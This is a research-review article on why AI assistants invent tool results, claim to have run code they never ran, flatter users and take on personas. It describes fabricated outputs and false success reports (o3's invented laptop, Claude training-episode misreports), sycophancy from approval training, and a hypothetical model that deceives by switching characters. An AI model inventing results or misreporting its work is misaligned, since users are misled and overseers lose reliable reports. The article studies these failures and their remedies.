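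A model that fills gaps with simulated data should do so most often when the data are absent, but in the "ok" rows, the rates for absent data were among the lowest. The highest rates were for responses that had something else in place of the value. Sethi and colleagues count an answer as a fabrication if it repeats a redaction mark or garbled text as though it were the value, so much of the 45.3% may be careless copying instead of invention.

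The harness delivered every response correctly, so a missing stop or a lost result can't explain these answers. The misleading status came from the tool. Sethi and colleagues suggest that harnesses detect unusable data and change the status to an error before passing the response to the model, which would help without changing the model.

Prompt wording also had an effect, as an instruction to base the answer on the returned value raised the rate of dishonest answers from 10.2% to 14.1%. In three other models, it raised fabrication by 6 to 17 percentage points. Such an instruction implies that there is a value to report. The researchers examined the prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

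The best remedy was to have the model write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on its own line before answering. This reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. An instruction to check the result, without naming a status for failure, reduced them only to 6.5%. The status line may work because the model continues from it, and an invented balance is very unlikely to follow "FAILED". Developers can also check the line with a simple program.

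Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model, and the judge belonged to the same family. One person checked a sample of only 30 labels. Still, the difference between "ok" and "error" is large. In each of the four prompts for which the researchers give a breakdown, at most one answer in 86 was dishonest after an explicit error.

### Training that rewards an answer

In reinforcement learning, a tool result that the model invents counts as its own text, so a good score for the final answer can reinforce the invention. More generally, rewarding confident reasoning could also make a model less likely to report that it can't do something.

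*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 296 tools and two sets of requests. In one, the user asked for a particular tool, but the model had none. In the other, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A judge model counted an answer as a hallucination if the model made up a tool or misused the one it had. An answer could therefore count without containing an invented result, though models often wrote an imaginary tool's output too.

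| Model | Hallucinations with no tool (%) | Hallucinations with an irrelevant tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat-tuned | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| The same, after training to call tools without reasoning first | 41.4 | 63.6 |
| The same, after training to reason and then call tools | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4 | 56.8 |

The two trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B had the same data and reward, and differed only in whether they had to reason before acting. The version that reasoned hallucinated much more, which is the paper's best evidence that reasoning contributes to the problem. But that version also learned much more from the training, reaching a reward of 0.45 on the tool tasks, compared with 0.28 for the other. It may have hallucinated more because it had acquired a stronger habit of calling tools.

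Habit doesn't fully explain the hallucinations. When Yin and colleagues trained the same model only on grade-school math problems, without tools, its hallucinations still rose on both sets. They also found that tool training hardly affected the model's general ability to follow instructions, which fell from 62.4 to 59.8 on one benchmark.

The Qwen3 results fit the paper's argument less well. With no tool available, turning reasoning on raised the number of hallucinations from 12 to 16 in 296 prompts, which could easily be chance. Qwen3-8B is also a reasoning model, yet it hallucinated far less here than the older Qwen2.5-7B did even before the added training. So a model can learn to reason without hallucinating as often as one did after Yin and colleagues' training.

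Removing the fault afterwards was difficult. An instruction not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide lowered the 90.2% rate only to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest answers lowered it to 55.8%, but also reduced the reward on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. The instruction didn't include a specific way to report the missing tool. A status line like the one in Sethi and colleagues' experiment might work better, but it might also fail because the model's habit is so strong.

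False reports have trended downward across Claude releases, according to Anthropic's records of its own training. A classifier flagged training episodes in which a model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. In environments the models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. More capable reasoning models therefore don't necessarily give more false reports, at least in the training environments of a company that monitors for them. The classifier flags only obvious cases, so the true rates are higher.

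### Claims to have run code

In *Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury and colleagues at the research lab Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it said it had used a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

o3's claim to own a laptop suggests that it was imitating programmers who post results online. They have usually run the code on their own computers, and some mention which one. Nobody designing a reward for o3 would have wanted it to claim to own a laptop, but a reward could still have encouraged the broader claim that it had tested its code, if graders preferred answers that appeared to have evidence behind them.

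Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini a program that it couldn't run and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written, because the correctness of the answer mattered. The model claimed to have done so, although its reasoning suggests that it knew it hadn't. They argue that this could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before they answer. They also propose other explanations and experiments to distinguish between them.

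Simulation alone explains this case less well. A model can continue a typical transcript without reasoning about whether the tool ran, but here the model had already written the relevant fact, and its final answer contradicted it. Pressure to give a satisfying answer, from training or from the user's insistence, seems a more likely cause.

### Comparing invented results with predicted ones

The content of invented results could help show whether an assistant is simulating the tool or has been rewarded for claiming success. Suppose a coding agent calls a program that runs its tests, and researchers have the model write the result under the tool tag many times. The model writes a pass 70% of the time and a failure 30% of the time. If the agent's fabricated results are the same kind of simulation, about 30% should also be failures, which the agent would then try to fix. If training has taught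 the model to claim success, nearly all should be passes.

The comparison has to use the model's own predictions, because real pass rates would be misleading. Language models already tend to predict success when they simulate an unfamiliar environment, as in the household game where a prompted model accepted a command that the real game rejects. That bias could lead a model to invent more passes than really occur, even if it was never rewarded for dishonesty.

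Many of the fabricated results reported in Claude Code are successes, such as passing tests and finished tasks. Users may be more likely to report these because they cause trouble. In the flight search, however, the invented price was about 38% higher than the real one. That wouldn't have pleased someone looking for cheap tickets, so it looks more like an ordinary wrong guess than an attempt to give a satisfying answer.

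## How models of the user and the tools shape the assistant's replies

What a model has learned about users and tools can also affect an ordinary reply, in which the model writes only the assistant's turn. Someone who asks about the weather in Oslo may be deciding what to wear or testing the tool. The model's estimate of which is more likely can shape the reply, even though the model writes none of the user's words.

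### The user inside the model

Researchers look for such guesses with probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. In an early study, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activity of a chat-tuned Llama 2 model. When they steered the model, shifting its activity to represent a different kind of user, its replies to the same conversation changed to suit that user.

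The steering matters because a probe can pick up information that the rest of the network ignores. These experiments showed that the model represents traits of its user and that altering those representations alters its replies. We can infer, fairly safely, that the model tailors its replies in the same way when nobody is steering it. People answer a child differently from a colleague, so a model that predicts answers well needs some estimate of who will read them.

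More recent steering work has focused on the assistant's own traits. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are patterns of internal activity that control such traits, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that adding one of these patterns to a model's activity produces the matching behavior. So researchers can make an assistant sycophantic without deliberately changing what it infers about the user.

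The user's messages can also shift the assistant's traits. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by another team that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's activity that tracks how much it behaves like an assistant. Emotional conversations tended to move models away from the assistant end of the axis, and the models behaved less like assistants.

### Tailoring, sycophancy and approval

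An estimate of the user explains how a reply can fit the person, but not why it should flatter them. Training on approval supplies a reason. Let z be what the user hopes to hear, and let r(y, z) be the chance that such a user approves of reply y. Training on approval favors the reply with the highest value of

Σ p(z | text) × r(y, z)

Suppose someone shares a short story and asks for an opinion. Users who hope for praise approve of praise 90% of the time and of criticism 50% of the time. Users who want to improve the story approve of praise 40% of the time and of criticism 90% of the time. If the conversation suggests an 80% chance that this user hopes for praise, praise has an expected approval of 80% and criticism 58%. If the user adds that an editor will read the story tomorrow, and that lowers the chance to 20%, expected approval becomes 50% for praise and 82% for criticism. The reply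 with the higher expected approval switches from praise to criticism, although the story hasn't changed. A more accurate estimate of the user therefore makes flattery more selective, but the incentive to flatter comes from rewarding approval.

This arithmetic describes the best possible reply and doesn't measure any actual model. Approval also may not be the only cause of sycophancy. People flatter one another in ordinary text, so a base model could learn to do it too. Readers argued about this in the comments on *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), an essay about where assistants' personalities come from. One reader blamed sycophancy on reinforcement learning from people's ratings. A reply cited studies that found sycophancy in base models and little increase after that training. After looking at the studies, the first reader conceded that the evidence was mixed. On one measure, a thousand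 steps of such training changed sycophancy by less than 5%. On another, it rose from about 20% to 30%. Large base models from Google and Anthropic were already sycophantic, while OpenAI's were not.

Those studies measured older models. Another commenter in the discussion of *the void* argued that developers had since begun to optimize much harder for users' approval and for leaderboards where people vote. The commenter attributed the striking flattery of one model OpenAI released to reinforcement learning, and read OpenAI's own account as confirming this. Base models have also become a poor baseline, because text collected since late 2023 contains a lot of chatbot output.

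Researchers have measured flattery in some base models that had no training on approval. The evidence that approval training caused the worst cases is good but indirect. No one knows how much pretraining and approval training each contribute to flattery in current assistants. Developers could find out by probing and steering a model's estimate of what the user hopes to hear at several points during approval training. If the training teaches the model to use an estimate it already had, the probes should stay about equally accurate while the effect of steering on praise grows.

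### Choosing an action by its likely result

An agent can use its knowledge of tools in a similar way. Because one network can learn both a policy for choosing actions and the effects of those actions, as Zhu explains, it can plan. It considers several actions, predicts the results of each, and picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ p(o | h, a) × V(o)

where h is the history, o a possible result and V(o) a score for how good the agent's position would be after that result.

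This kind of planning helps only to the extent that the model's predictions are right. In the household game, an agent tried to "put" a tissue box somewhere, although the game accepts only "move". Suppose placing the box scores 1 and a rejected command scores 0.8, because it wastes a step. If the model gave "put" a 90% chance of working and "move" a 60% chance, their expected scores would be 0.98 and 0.92, and the agent would choose "put", which always fails.

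Agents sometimes make these predictions in their written reasoning, as the Qwen models did for the output of terminal commands. A policy can also absorb the same knowledge without writing out any prediction. An agent that avoids a bad command may be predicting the error, or it may just have learned that the command seldom precedes success, and we can't tell which from its choice alone. Training experiments can test this more directly by giving a model extra practice at predicting what tools return and checking whether its actions improve.

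### Scoring the tools' words during reinforcement learning

Lu and colleagues added this practice to reinforcement learning. Their total loss is

L = L(actions) + λ × L(results)

The first term is the usual loss on the agent's tokens, weighted by the advantage. The second penalizes errors in predicting what the environment returned. Both terms update the same weights, and the record already contains the real results, so the method needs no extra attempts and adds only about 2% to training time. After training, the agent acts as usual and doesn't write out predicted results.

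The extra loss covers the 75% of steps at which the agent was least certain what to do. Its weight, λ, is 1 minus the average reward across a group of attempts at the same task, with reward measured as a fraction of the maximum. If two of eight attempts earn the full reward and the others earn nothing, λ is 0.75. As the agent masters the task, λ falls to zero.

The researchers also replaced the log loss. For a token to which the model gave probability p, they use 1 − p instead of −log p, and they ignore tokens whose probability is already above 20%. With log loss, the gradient on the token's score (its logit) has size 1 − p, so it is largest for tokens that nobody could predict. With the replacement, its size is p × (1 − p). If the model gives a temperature in Oslo a probability of 1/12, the gradient shrinks from 0.92 to 0.08. For a random product code with a probability of 0.001, it shrinks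 about a thousandfold.

This makes the model imitate the tool less faithfully. Log loss rewards matching the true spread of results, but the expected value of 1 − p is 1 − Σ q(x) × p(x), which is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the single most likely token. The 20% cutoff stops that push early, but the loss still isn't designed to reproduce the spread.

The agents were Qwen2.5 chat models. The table gives success rates in percent for the two simulated environments and average scores for the search questions. All results use one standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

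| Task | Parameters | Usual loss | With the loss on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 1.5 billion | 70.0 | 77.9 |
| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 1.5 billion | 60.6 | 68.6 |
| WebShop | 7 billion | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| Seven sets of search questions | 3 billion | 43.9 | 44.8 |
| Seven sets of search questions | 7 billion | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Two controls on the smallest model indicate that most of the gain depends on learning what each action really does. When the researchers paired actions with the wrong results, success was 72.2% on ALFWorld and 61.2% on WebShop. With random tokens as the results, it was 69.8% and 60.8%. This is the strongest measured evidence that predicting tool outputs can improve an agent's choices.

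With ordinary log loss on the results, however, the agent scored 68.5% and 57.2%, worse than with no added loss. The pretraining objective that teaches a model to write a tool's output can therefore make the model a worse agent.

The largest gain was on WebShop, where the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 4.0% with the usual loss to 62.2%. When every attempt at a task fails, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the rewards, but it can still learn from the store's responses. The result is better seen as the rescue of a failed training run than as a typical gain.

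The method may have another advantage that the experiments didn't isolate. The model learns from the results of actions it chose itself, so it avoids the false inferences it could draw from records of experts' actions.

### Whether the next result is the right target

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* that a tool's next response is often the wrong thing to learn to predict, because it contains whatever the environment reveals, which may not be what the agent needs to know. For example, opening a refrigerator in a household game returns a list of its contents, but an agent that has to cool some lettuce may need to know whether it must be holding the lettuce first.

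In this method, the agent reads the situation before acting and writes down three beliefs about the environment and three open questions. Software retrieves relevant steps from records of earlier attempts. A 30-billion-parameter model then writes a note that corrects the beliefs and answers the questions as far as the records allow, and the agent is trained to predict the note.

They compared this with training on the next response itself, or on a summary of it for WebShop. Each agent then learned from 32 recorded attempts and finally went through reinforcement learning. These are the success rates, in percent, for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

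| Test | No training on the environment | Predicting the next response | Predicting the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, before reinforcement learning | 12.0 | 3.1 | 24.7 |
| WebShop, before reinforcement learning | 4.2 | 2.1 | 10.7 |
| ALFWorld, after reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 76.8 | 83.1 |
| WebShop, after reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 67.2 | 73.4 |

A separate test used four environments and no reinforcement learning. In it, predicting raw responses raised success on science experiments from 70.2% to 79.8% but lowered it on WebShop from 94.5% to 83.0%. The notes helped in all four environments.

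The advantage remained when a 7-billion-parameter agent wrote its own notes, which suggests that it didn't come only from a larger model's knowledge. The notes weren't especially accurate, either. A panel of judge models found that the records supported 80% of the notes' claims, and people who checked a small sample put the figure at 70%.

Predicting the next response still helped after reinforcement learning, so "wrong target" is too strong. Cai and colleagues also compared their notes with ordinary log loss before reinforcement learning, not with the modified loss that Lu and colleagues apply during it. The two sets of results are compatible, and both suggest that reproducing everything a tool returns is an inefficient way to learn the part that matters for acting. They also suggest that an assistant can get better at using a tool without getting better at writing the tool's output, because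 the notes describe the environment in prose and never imitate its format.

These agents were all small, and they worked on shopping, household, science, crafting and search tasks. The claim that large deployed assistants choose actions partly by predicting results is an inference from such experiments and from the models' written reasoning.

### The assistant as a character

In the Oslo string, the network also has to predict the assistant. In *the void*, nostalgebraist argues that this character was barely defined at first. Developers asked base models to continue dialogues with a helpful AI before any such AI existed, and specified little about it beyond being helpful, honest and harmless. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist adds that most of an assistant's noticeable traits were either chosen by people early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or invented by models to fill the gaps.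 One commenter compares this to improvising the part of an alien from a script that describes the alien's planet in detail but not its motives.

Later models are also trained on what people wrote about earlier ones. *What is the Base Model Simulation of Human AI-Assistant Conversation?* describes a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude 4, in which an early version sometimes wrote text resembling published transcripts of an experiment on Claude's predecessor. In the post's own experiment, a DeepSeek base model wrote conversations between people and future assistants, and in some of them the supposed human was plainly another language model. These examples don't show how much of an assistant's everyday behavior comes from such text.

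If the account in *the void* is right, a better-specified character should behave more consistently, but this is still a conjecture. Commenters proposed training an assistant to resemble a real person who wrote a lot, such as Abraham Lincoln, and checking whether it is less erratic than the usual assistant. nostalgebraist ran a bot trained on their own blog for years, but considers it a poor test, partly because its first versions used weak GPT-2 models.

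Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, make a more testable claim. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict what training on a reply will do, they ask what sort of character would write it. A strict version of the idea treats each training example as evidence about which of two characters, A and B, is speaking:

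odds of A over B afterwards = odds before × p(reply | prompt, A) / p(reply | prompt, B)

Suppose a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as an honest assistant to slip a security flaw into code unasked, and the network starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the speaker is malicious. One such example raises the odds to 1 to 50, and three raise them to 8 to 1. If the prompt asks for insecure code, both characters are about equally likely to write it, so the odds barely change.

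Experiments agree with the direction of this prediction. Models trained to write insecure code expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations, but the effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code. Researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that controlled much of this misbehavior and also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. The explanation that training selected a character the network had already learned is inferred from these measurements.

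The same view explains why assistants sometimes speak as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and o3 claimed to own a laptop. If the network builds its assistant from human characters, the assistant may keep some of their biographical details.

Outside the chat format, even a heavily trained model often reverts to plain prediction. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without role tags, it treated the request as part of a programmer's notebook file and wrote the rest of the file's metadata.

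### The assistant's preferences in the user's turn

One experiment by Marks and colleagues shows the assistant's character affecting the words the model writes for the user. A user's message tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss will decide its task. Heads means a probability puzzle, which the model likes, and tails means planning to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with other tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, it consistently favored the side that led to the preferred task. The base model gave the two sides about equal chances.

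The measured effect shows that a chat-tuned model isn't a neutral simulator of its user, but the cause is still unknown. The network may give the assistant's traits to every character it writes, including the user, or it may have learned that conversations tend to go the way the assistant would like.

If a coding agent asks the user a question and then writes the user's answer itself, that answer could therefore lean towards what the agent prefers as well as towards what users usually say. Nobody has tested this on real incidents, and a coin toss between a puzzle and mass poisoning is a much starker choice than whether to commit some code.

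### What heavy reinforcement learning might add

Several readers of *the void* objected that it says too little about reinforcement learning. One, who posts as evhub, imagined a network with only two characters, one good and one bad. Evhub argued that pretraining text about dangerous AI might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, but that later training applies far more pressure and would determine which character the network plays.

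In the formula above, two bits are a factor of four. A hundred training examples that each favor the good character by two to one add up to a hundred bits, which would far outweigh that factor. But another commenter pointed out that many characters, including deceptive ones, could behave well throughout training. If two characters write the same replies in training, every example has a ratio of 1, so no number of examples changes a fourfold advantage from pretraining. Both arguments are conjectures about real networks because they assume that training works roughly like weighing evidence, which a third commenter doubted.

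Reinforcement learning could also produce behavior that no character accounts for. Marks and colleagues note that networks have learned chess and Go without human examples to imitate. They also describe how a chat model could deceive people although none of its characters lies. Suppose it can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Training rewards it for being well informed but also for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as Alice but switch to Bob, who can honestly deny knowing about those Olympics, whenever someone mentions them. The switching would be deceptive, and studying either character wouldn't reveal it.

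Evidence is mixed on whether later training teaches models much that is new. Models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain an ability their base versions lacked. Defenders of the character view reply, as *preface to simulacra and simulators* does, that reinforcement learning needs an assistant character to start from and that most of a chatbot's knowledge comes from prediction. This is true of how assistants begin, but it doesn't show what they become after a long run of reinforcement learning.

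Marks and colleagues didn't find that their model had become a worse guide to assistants' behavior during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training. But in April 2026, nostalgebraist's *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* reported that assistants seemed to be losing coherence as they became more capable. Both are impressions, not measurements, and a loss of coherence could come from heavy reinforcement learning or from a character that nobody specified properly.

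Developers could get a better answer by repeating the coin-toss test at intervals during a long run of reinforcement learning, using one task the assistant says it prefers and another that has earned it more reward. If the model's completions of the user's sentence shifted towards the rewarded task while the assistant's stated preferences stayed the same, the assistant's character alone would no longer explain what the model writes.
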